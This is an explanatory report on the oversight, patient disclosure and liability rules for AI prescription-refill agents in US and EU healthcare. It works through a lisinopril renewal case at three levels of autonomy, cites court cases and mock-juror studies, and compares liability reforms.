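Suppose a patient is admitted with dangerously high potassium after the agent renewed her lisinopril. The hospital must record and investigate the case, because Medicare requires hospitals to track adverse events and analyse their causes. If the agent is a medical device and may have contributed to a serious injury, the hospital must also tell the manufacturer within ten working days. If the patient dies, the hospital must report the death to the FDA as well as the manufacturer. But nobody has settled whether a refill agent is a device, so the hospital can't be sure these reporting duties apply.

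The Joint Commission and CHAI want hospitals to report AI incidents confidentially to an independent body, such as a patient safety organisation, which collects reports under federal legal protection. They prefer voluntary reporting because they think new rules could stifle innovation. Confidentiality probably encourages candour, but it also means a hospital choosing an AI agent for prescription refills can't look up which products caused harm elsewhere. And voluntary reports can't show how often incidents happen, because nobody knows how many go unreported.

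Withdrawing an agent gets the least attention in the guidance. A hospital may retire an agent because its performance has drifted, its vendor has closed, or something better exists. The hospital must then close the agent's account, move waiting requests to staff, and tell patients who expect automatic renewals about the change.

The hospital should copy the agent's logs before the vendor's contract ends. Under HIPAA, the vendor's agreement must require the vendor to return or destroy patient data at that point, if feasible. If a patient later reports an injury, the logs may be the only evidence of, for example, which potassium result the agent used.

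### What patients must be told

Since January 2025, California has required clinics and hospitals to add a notice when generative AI writes a message about a patient's health. The message must also explain how to reach a person. Messages about appointments or bills are exempt, as are any that a licensed clinician has read and reviewed.

That last exemption is justified only if review catches errors. In the inbox simulation, physicians let about two thirds of the flawed drafts through, and the California law would have allowed those replies to reach patients without a notice. The law also covers only messages, so it requires no notice when the refill agent sends a prescription to the pharmacy without writing to the patient.

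Texas law covers more uses of AI. Besides the 2025 law on diagnostic uses, a second law, in force since January 2026, requires providers to disclose in plain language the AI they use in relation to a health care service or treatment. They must do this no later than the day the service begins, or as soon as reasonably possible in an emergency. The requirement would cover a silent prescription renewal. But a line in the forms at a first visit might satisfy it, and few patients would remember that line when a prescription arrived a year later.

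California bans AI products from implying, in their advertising or in how they work, that they hold a health care licence. A refill agent called "Dr. Refill" would plainly risk breaking this ban. An automatic message signed with the name of a physician who never saw it might also do so, because the patient would think a licensed person had considered her case.

None of these laws lets a patient refuse AI. Patients can refuse a treatment, but they usually can't choose which software the hospital uses. They have more control over AI note-taking in states such as California, where everyone in a confidential conversation must consent to a recording. For other uses of AI, the Joint Commission and CHAI say only that patients should be notified "when appropriate" and that hospitals should obtain consent "where and when relevant". Hackensack Meridian Health tells patients that they can ask their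 care team how AI supports their care, but patients who don't suspect that AI is involved may not ask.

A right to refuse would be practical for refills, because a nurse can handle the request instead. It would be much less practical for a sepsis alert that scans every chart on a ward.

Most patients want to be told when AI is used in their care. Platt, Nong and colleagues (2024) asked about 2,000 US adults whether they wanted to be notified. About 63% said this was "very true" of them, and about 5% said it was not true. In a separate survey analysis by Nong and Platt (2025), about two thirds of respondents had low trust in their health system to use AI responsibly.

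A notice that AI wrote a message seems to put patients off only slightly. Cavalier and colleagues (2025) showed more than 1,400 people sample replies to patients' messages. Participants slightly preferred the replies AI had written, but were slightly less satisfied when told that AI was the author. More than three quarters were satisfied either way. Someone with a frightening symptom might mind more than people rating sample replies.

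The most useful notice would reach the patient when the AI system acts. The refill agent could notify her that software renewed her lisinopril using her blood test from March, and that she can reply to reach a nurse. If she had another test in June, she could then point out that the software missed it before she takes the tablets.

### Clinics that can't run such a programme

A practice with three physicians has no chief medical officer, data scientist or board. Sponsors say their guidance is for such places too. CHAI (2025) promised guidance for hospitals and health systems "no matter their resource level", and Pennic (2026) describes its later playbooks as suitable for anything from major academic centres to community clinics with few resources. The Joint Commission and CHAI let an organisation use its existing staff and procedures and get help with monitoring from the vendor. The Joint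 Commission's certification, however, is for hospitals and health systems, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*.

Small practices also face lighter legal requirements. Regulators consider a practice's size and resources when judging whether its efforts against discrimination were reasonable, and physicians' offices don't have to report device injuries. This saves small practices work, but their patients face the same risks from a refill agent as a hospital's patients do.

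A small practice handles too few refills to measure how often rare errors occur, so it has to rely on outside evidence, ideally from a network of similar clinics and not only the vendor. It can still run 50 old refill requests through the agent, which will probably show whether the agent can read the practice's own laboratory results.

One physician can be responsible for the agent, keep a one-page list of what it may do, and review a few of its renewals every week. If nobody has time even for that, the practice isn't ready to let software send prescriptions. It could still use the agent to gather blood test dates and prepare the order, with a clinician checking the chart before signing.

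## Who is accountable when a patient is harmed?

After an injury, someone may deserve blame, a licensing board may need to decide whether a clinician is safe to practise, and a court may have to decide who pays. The person who pays is often not the person at fault. Tanner (2026), in *The liability battle over medical AI is coming*, quotes Brian Anderson, the head of CHAI, as saying that in most US states the health care provider remains "the liable party", whether or not AI is used. He also describes a "standoff" between hospitals and the leading AI companies over who will control and be responsible for agents.

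### Blame, discipline and compensation

Moral responsibility depends on what people knew and could control. For example, a nurse who approved a harmful renewal because the screen showed the wrong potassium result may deserve no blame.

Professional discipline protects future patients. A board can act against a careless clinician even if nobody was hurt, and it can take no action against one who acted reasonably, even if the patient died. It cannot discipline software, so it can deal only with the human part of an error.

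Legal liability is the duty to compensate, and it doesn't always require blame. A hospital pays for an employee's negligence even if its managers did everything right. Liability can still affect a physician's career, because US insurers must report any malpractice payment for a named physician to the National Practitioner Data Bank, which hospitals consult when they hire. A payment made only on the hospital's behalf does not go on a physician's record. Physicians therefore have reason to care who the defendant is, even when insurance covers the full payment.

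### Malpractice, hospital liability and product liability

In a malpractice case, the patient must prove that the clinician owed a duty of care, fell below the standard of care, and so caused an injury. The standard of care is what a reasonably competent clinician would have done in the same circumstances. A clinician who follows bad advice from software is therefore negligent if a competent clinician would have rejected it, but not if a competent clinician would have accepted it too.

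Ridley's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues* reports on a 2019 article in which Price and colleagues advised physicians to learn when an algorithm applies and how much confidence to place in it. They also argued that physicians have a legal reason to keep to standard care whatever the software recommends, because courts rarely fault standard care. That argument may not hold for long, because if most clinics adopt software that checks potassium before every prescription renewal, a clinic without it may fall below the standard.

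A hospital can be liable for its employees' negligence. Since a 1965 Illinois decision, *Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital*, many courts have also held hospitals liable for their own negligence. Medical Economics (2025) lists validation, training, consent and auditing among the duties a hospital might neglect when it adopts AI. The Joint Commission and CHAI's guidance is voluntary, but a patient's lawyer could use it as evidence of what a careful hospital does.

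A patient who sues the developer under product liability law has to show that the product had a defect in its manufacture, design or warnings. US courts have disagreed over whether software is a product or a service, and product liability doesn't apply to services. The AI LEAD Act, a bill introduced in the Senate in 2025, would define AI systems as products.

FDA review can also block a claim. Under the Supreme Court's 2008 decision in *Riegel v. Medtronic*, patients generally can't bring state-law claims over the safety of a device that has passed premarket approval, the FDA's most demanding review. Automated insulin pumps have gone through that review. Most AI devices take an easier route, and claims against them can usually proceed. Medical Economics notes that in *Dickson v. Dexcom* (2024), a Louisiana court considered whether claims are also blocked for devices that take a third route,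 De Novo, as the diabetic eye test did. A developer that keeps its refill agent outside the FDA's jurisdiction avoids the review but loses this defence.

### One dangerous renewal at three autonomy levels

Suppose a patient takes lisinopril, and a blood test on Monday shows a potassium level of 6.2 mmol/L, well above the refill design's example limit of 5.0. The result is in her chart. On Thursday, a faulty update makes the AI read last year's normal result instead, and the drug is renewed. Ten days later she is in intensive care with a dangerous heart rhythm.

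At A1, the AI advises renewal and a physician writes the prescription, so this is an ordinary malpractice case. An expert will testify that a competent physician looks at the latest potassium result before renewing lisinopril, and anyone who opened the chart would have seen it. If the hospital employs the physician, it is liable too. The developer will reply that it only gave advice. It may add that it owed its duty to warn to the physician, under a rule US courts call the learned intermediary doctrine.

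At A2, the AI prepares the prescription and the physician clicks to approve it. Her signature has the same legal effect as before, but the conditions of review now matter more. If the approval screen showed "potassium normal" with no date, her defence is stronger, and so is the patient's claim about the product's design. If the hospital gave her 400 drafts and thirty seconds for each, it may have been negligent in its staffing. The log could help either side, since it may also show that she spent four seconds on this patient.

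At A3, the agent sends the prescription without human review. The physician named on it made no decision about this patient, so the patient's lawyer would have to challenge the earlier decision to let the agent act or the way the physician supervised it. Employers are liable for their employees' actions, but US courts have not generally extended this rule to software, so a claim against the hospital would concern its own choices, such as failing to test the update. The developer can no longer argue that a clinician made the final decision.

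| | Clinician | Hospital | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1, advice | Main defendant | Liable if it employs the clinician | Can argue that a clinician decided |
| A2, click | Main defendant, with a better defence if the screen misled | Also exposed over staffing and training | Exposed over the design of the screen |
| A3, alone | Exposed mainly over supervision | Exposed over selection, testing and monitoring | Strongest claim, if the patient can prove a defect |

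As the AI gains autonomy, responsibility moves toward the organisations that control it, which seems fair, but the patient's case may also get harder to pursue. At A1 she needs one medical expert and her own chart, while at A3 she may also need software engineers, the developer's records of the update, and enough money for a legal dispute with a company over both.

### What courts have decided

There is little case law on who is liable when an AI system harms a patient. In a 2024 review, Mello and Guha found only 51 US cases in which people claimed that software of any kind had physically injured them.

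The best-known medical case is a wrongful death suit in Alabama over a screening tool for heart abnormalities, described in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026). The developer was not liable because its licensing agreement left the final medical decisions to doctors. That reasoning fits A1 and perhaps A2. It would be odd to apply it to an A3 agent, because the company would be selling software to act alone under a contract that assigns every decision to a doctor.

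A federal appeals court ruled the other way in 2022 in *Lowe v. Cerner*, a case about software for entering hospital orders. A physician ordered oxygen monitoring for a patient after surgery, believing it would start at once, but the software scheduled it for the next morning. The patient suffered brain damage. The court let the family's claim about the software's design go forward, even though a physician had entered the order. This case resembles a misleading approval screen at A2 more closely than any of the AI cases do.

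Outside medicine, a federal judge in Florida ruled in 2025 that a family could bring product liability claims against Character.AI over design defects in its chatbot app. Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts around the country are concluding that the companies that design, train and deploy AI are responsible for what it does. Courts may be moving that way, but no US court seems to have decided a case about an agent that prescribed by itself.

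### How mock jurors judge a clinician who disagreed with the AI

Experiments with mock jurors give some idea of how a trial might go. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Bernstein and colleagues asked about 1,300 US adults to judge a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. Some read that the radiologist had used no AI, while others read that the AI had also found nothing, or that it had flagged the abnormality and the radiologist had disagreed. The table shows the share who sided with the patient.

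| Missed finding | No AI | AI also found nothing | AI flagged it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain bleed | 56.3% | 50.0% | 72.9% |
| Lung cancer | 65.2% | 63.5% | 78.7% |

The radiologist fared 13 to 17 percentage points worse after disagreeing with an AI that proved right than after using no AI. The AI's agreement helped very little.

When participants learned that half of the AI's alarms were false, the share siding with the patient in the brain bleed case fell from 72.9% to 48.8%, but the share changed much less in the cancer case. A physician who overrides a system with many false alarms may therefore want the jury to see its error rate, which gives physicians a reason to ask vendors for that information.

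An earlier study by Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 US adults about a physician choosing a drug dose. When the AI recommended the standard dose, participants judged physicians who accepted it more favorably than those who rejected it. When the AI recommended an unusual dose, physicians who rejected it and gave standard care were not similarly protected. This casts some doubt on the idea that standard care is always the safe choice before a jury. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports new research that also found that disagreeing with AI could make a malpractice suit harder for a doctor to win.

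These participants gave an opinion after reading a page or two, whereas real jurors hear experts, receive instructions from a judge and deliberate together. Most malpractice claims also end before a jury hears them. In Bernstein's study, the AI's alarm was right in every case where the radiologist rejected it, so the study doesn't show how jurors would treat a physician who followed a false alarm and harmed someone.

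Even so, physicians can't know in advance which warnings are right, and a physician who has read these results has a reason to go along with the AI. For refills, that probably means accepting every warning, which would delay tablets for some patients but seldom injure them. Going along with the AI is more worrying when it recommends a treatment. If the law punishes physicians more for disagreeing with the AI than for agreeing, they will exercise less of the independent judgement that review is supposed to provide.

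### The AMA's liability framework

The AMA's framework of October 29, 2026, gives physicians, developers and health care organisations distinct responsibilities. Vaidya (2026), in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*, summarises its main argument that physicians shouldn't have to stand between clinical AI and patient harm when so much of the AI's development and deployment is outside their control. According to Tanner, the AMA would hold accountable whoever is best able to understand a tool's risks and prevent the harm. The AMA says this clarity protects patients and supports "trustworthy, responsible innovation". Its report *AI and the Practice of Medicine* examines physicians' responsibility and accountability for patient care more broadly.

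The principle resembles Guido Calabresi's idea that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. In the lisinopril case, the developer would be accountable if an update made the AI read the wrong result, the hospital if the laboratory feed had been broken for a week and nobody fixed it, and the physician if the screen displayed 6.2 in red and she signed anyway. The principle is sensible, but someone has to find out which of these happened, and a patient can't do that without the logs.

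In November the AMA went further and called for federal and state laws to protect physicians when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. According to Bettelheim, it also wants AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. The AMA says a hospital, insurer or vendor that requires physicians to use a particular product should be responsible for the resulting errors. An earlier AMA policy, described in Nashville Medical News' *AMA advances new principles to put AI into practice*, would likewise assign "all applicable liability" to whoever mandates the use of AI.

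Much would depend on the words "as intended". If a vendor's instructions tell physicians to check every laboratory result before signing, a physician who missed the potassium result did not use the product as intended and would get no protection. Vendors could narrow that protection as much as they liked by writing stricter instructions.

The shield could also hurt patients. If the law bars a claim against the physician, and FDA approval blocks the claim against the manufacturer, the patient may have nobody to sue except perhaps the hospital. Compulsory insurance guarantees that the developer can pay, but the patient still has to win the case. A shield would be easier to defend if the same law also lowered the burden of proof for patients who sue the developer.

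The AMA had already asked the White House for policies that would limit "physician liability for AI errors and performance issues". Yet Medical Economics' *AMA panel calls for transparency federal oversight to address rapid AI expansion* reports that a speaker on an AMA panel told physicians they were "ultimately responsible for patient outcomes". The speaker was arguing for more disclosure by developers, which serves the same purpose as the AMA's request, but a plaintiff's lawyer could quote the statement against a physician.

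### Contracts that move the cost

In its framework, the AMA also criticizes indemnification clauses in vendors' contracts, according to Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*. An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's losses. A vendor may ask the hospital to indemnify it for any claim arising from use of the software, and may also cap what the hospital can recover from the vendor.

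Suppose the lisinopril patient wins $2 million, and the jury assigns 60% of the fault to the developer, 30% to the hospital and 10% to the physician. Unless the contract says otherwise, the developer owes $1.2 million. If the hospital has agreed to indemnify the developer, the hospital pays that sum as well as its own $600,000. In some states the patient may collect the full $2 million from the hospital, which then has to seek the developer's $1.2 million share from the developer. If the contract caps the developer's liability at a year's fees, say $80,000, the hospital is left to cover the remaining $1.12 million of that share.

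Contract clauses that shift liability from the developer to the clinic don't bind the patient, who never signed them. They mainly affect safety, because a developer that expects someone else to pay has less reason to test its updates carefully. They can also leave the clinic uninsured for these claims, since malpractice policies often exclude liability the policyholder took on by contract.

The KevinMD opinion piece *Clinical AI liability lands on you not the vendor* (2026) argues that vendors' blanket disclaimers worked when software scheduled appointments but don't work when it writes a suicide risk assessment. It asks vendors for clear performance claims, a defined intended use and "real indemnification", in which the vendor would cover the clinician. A large hospital can negotiate for that, but a three-physician practice will probably get the standard terms. A law that voided the worst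 clauses would therefore help small practices most.

### What developers, hospitals and insurers want

Developers don't all take the same position. Digital Diagnostics, which makes the eye test and accepts liability for its software's errors, welcomed the AMA's view that makers of autonomous systems should accept that liability. AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, told the FDA to keep its current methods for evaluating generative AI and to avoid monitoring requirements that aren't based on a product's actual risk. Anderson thinks Doctronic's malpractice insurance may be a sign that more technology companies will accept a share of liability for partly autonomous software.

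Accepting liability is easier when a product has a narrow, fixed use. The eye test performs one task on standard photographs, so its developer can estimate how often it will be wrong and price the insurance. The developer of a general agent can't predict what each hospital will connect it to, so the agent's error rate is harder to estimate.

Hospitals generally want developers to be responsible for monitoring performance, arguing that AI systems are too opaque for buyers to find their flaws. This argument is sound for flaws inside the model but weak for problems only the hospital can see, such as a broken laboratory feed or an overloaded nurse. Anderson says health systems also fear that an agent will act outside their protected systems and expose patients' records.

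Insurers have started to limit what they cover. Since January 2026, the insurance data company Verisk has offered standard wording that lets insurers exclude generative AI from general liability policies. Separate malpractice policies cover professional services, but an insurer might dispute whether a renewal that no professional saw counts as one. A hospital should ask its malpractice insurer about this before it moves an agent to A3. Indigo's *AI Liability & Medical Malpractice* asks which doctors are "already in the crosshairs". Indigo sells malpractice cover, so it has an incentive to worry its customers, but it also needs to predict accurately whom patients will sue.

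### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that a human operator can take the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over what happened. This protects the reputation of the technology and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

Elish's examples come from older technologies. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a control panel light misled operators into thinking a valve had closed, yet much of the blame fell on them. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 and the autopilot disconnected, leaving a confusing situation to pilots who had little practice at flying by hand at that altitude. All 228 people on board died, and public accounts focused on the pilots' mistakes. In a later case that fits her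 argument even better, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors declined to charge the company, but the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment.

A physician who approves an AI's drafts all day is in a similar position. She didn't choose the software or set the pace of work, and experiments suggest that she will miss many of the AI's errors even if she is conscientious. Medical Economics' *Are physicians at fault for AI errors?* describes a *JAMA Health Forum* brief that calls this a "no-win" scenario, in which physicians are expected to rely on opaque tools while bearing full accountability. The brief also warns of burnout. On this view, putting a clinician in the loop can make patients less safe, because the hospital and developer can blame the clinician and leave the system unchanged.

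The usual argument for making one named person accountable is that parties who share responsibility can each wait for another to fix the fault. A named person has a reason to ask difficult questions before the agent goes live, and a patient who wants an explanation knows whom to call. A physician who could lose their licence may refuse to work with a dangerous system when a company's sales team would not.

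That reply is right that someone must be named, but it need not be the reviewer. The executive accountable for the agent can require an update to be tested, hire another nurse or switch the agent off. Naming the executive gives the patient someone to hold to account without punishing the reviewing clinician for conditions set by others. The reviewer should still answer for what he or she could control, such as signing without looking at a result that was on the screen when there was time to read it.

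### The European Union's Product Liability Directive

From December 9, 2026, EU countries must apply a new Product Liability Directive that treats software, including AI, as a product, whether it runs on a hospital's computer or in the cloud. American courts still disagree on whether software is a product. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. It also excludes pure information, so it covers software that applies a refill protocol but not the written protocol itself.

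Liability is strict, so the patient must prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but she need not prove that the developer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning after sale.

Several of its rules would help the lisinopril patient:

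- If she presents a plausible claim, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. If the developer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, she may need to show only that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely.
- The developer remains responsible for defects that come from its own updates, and for failing to supply an update that safety required.
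- A physician's mistaken click does not reduce what the developer owes her, though the developer may seek a contribution from the physician or hospital afterwards.
- No contract can exclude or limit the developer's liability to her.

The fourth rule matters most for oversight. An American developer can hope that a clinician's approval will shift much of the liability away from it, but that approval doesn't protect a European developer against the patient's claim. Under the directive, a court also presumes that a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. Once Article 14 of the AI Act applies to medical devices in August 2028, the lack of a stop button could therefore help a patient win.

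The new rules cover only products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, so the 1985 directive will govern many existing systems for years. They also don't cover whether a hospital or clinician was negligent, which remains a matter for national law. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to help people prove negligence claims involving AI but withdrew it in 2025. Under the new rules, however, a hospital that builds its own refill agent may count as a manufacturer, because the definition includes those who develop a product for their own use. Building a system in-house could therefore avoid some duties under the AI Act but may bring more liability.

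### Three ways to change who pays

The simplest reform is strict developer liability, under which the developer pays for any injury caused by an error in its software. The developer can correct a fault for every clinic at once and spread the cost of injuries across its customers through the price. But developers don't control everything that makes an agent dangerous. A hospital that knew the developer would always pay would have less reason to repair its laboratory feed. Small developers without enough insurance might also go bankrupt after one bad update, leaving injured patients without compensation.

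Enterprise liability would let the patient claim against the organisation that provided the care, or against the hospital and developer together, without suing any individual clinician. Kenneth Abraham and Paul Weiler proposed a version for hospitals in the 1990s. The patient would not have to work out whether a software update or a laboratory feed had caused the error, because the hospital and developer, which both have the necessary records, would settle that between themselves. Indemnity clauses would then be useful for agreeing in advance who fixes what. But this works best between parties of similar size, and a small clinic facing a large technology company would need legal limits on what the contract could impose.

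No-fault compensation would remove most of the dispute. New Zealand has paid for medical injuries this way since the 1970s, and patients there have to show that treatment caused the injury, but not that anyone was negligent. In the United States, a federal programme for vaccine injuries is funded by a tax on each dose of 75 cents per disease prevented. A similar fund for refill agents might charge a fee for each renewal. With an average payment of $150,000, the fee before administrative costs would have to be $3 if one renewal in 50,000 caused an injury, or 30 cents if one in 500,000 did.

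Such a fund would pay sooner and spare clinicians a lawsuit. It would not end disputes about cause, since a patient with kidney disease might have had high potassium without the drug. Payments may also be low. Congress capped the vaccine programme's award for pain and suffering at $250,000 in 1986 and has never raised it. The more serious risk is that developers would stop worrying about harm once everyone shared the cost. Charging each developer according to its own record of injuries would restore some of the incentive to prevent harm if clinics reported injuries reliably, which few are now required to do.
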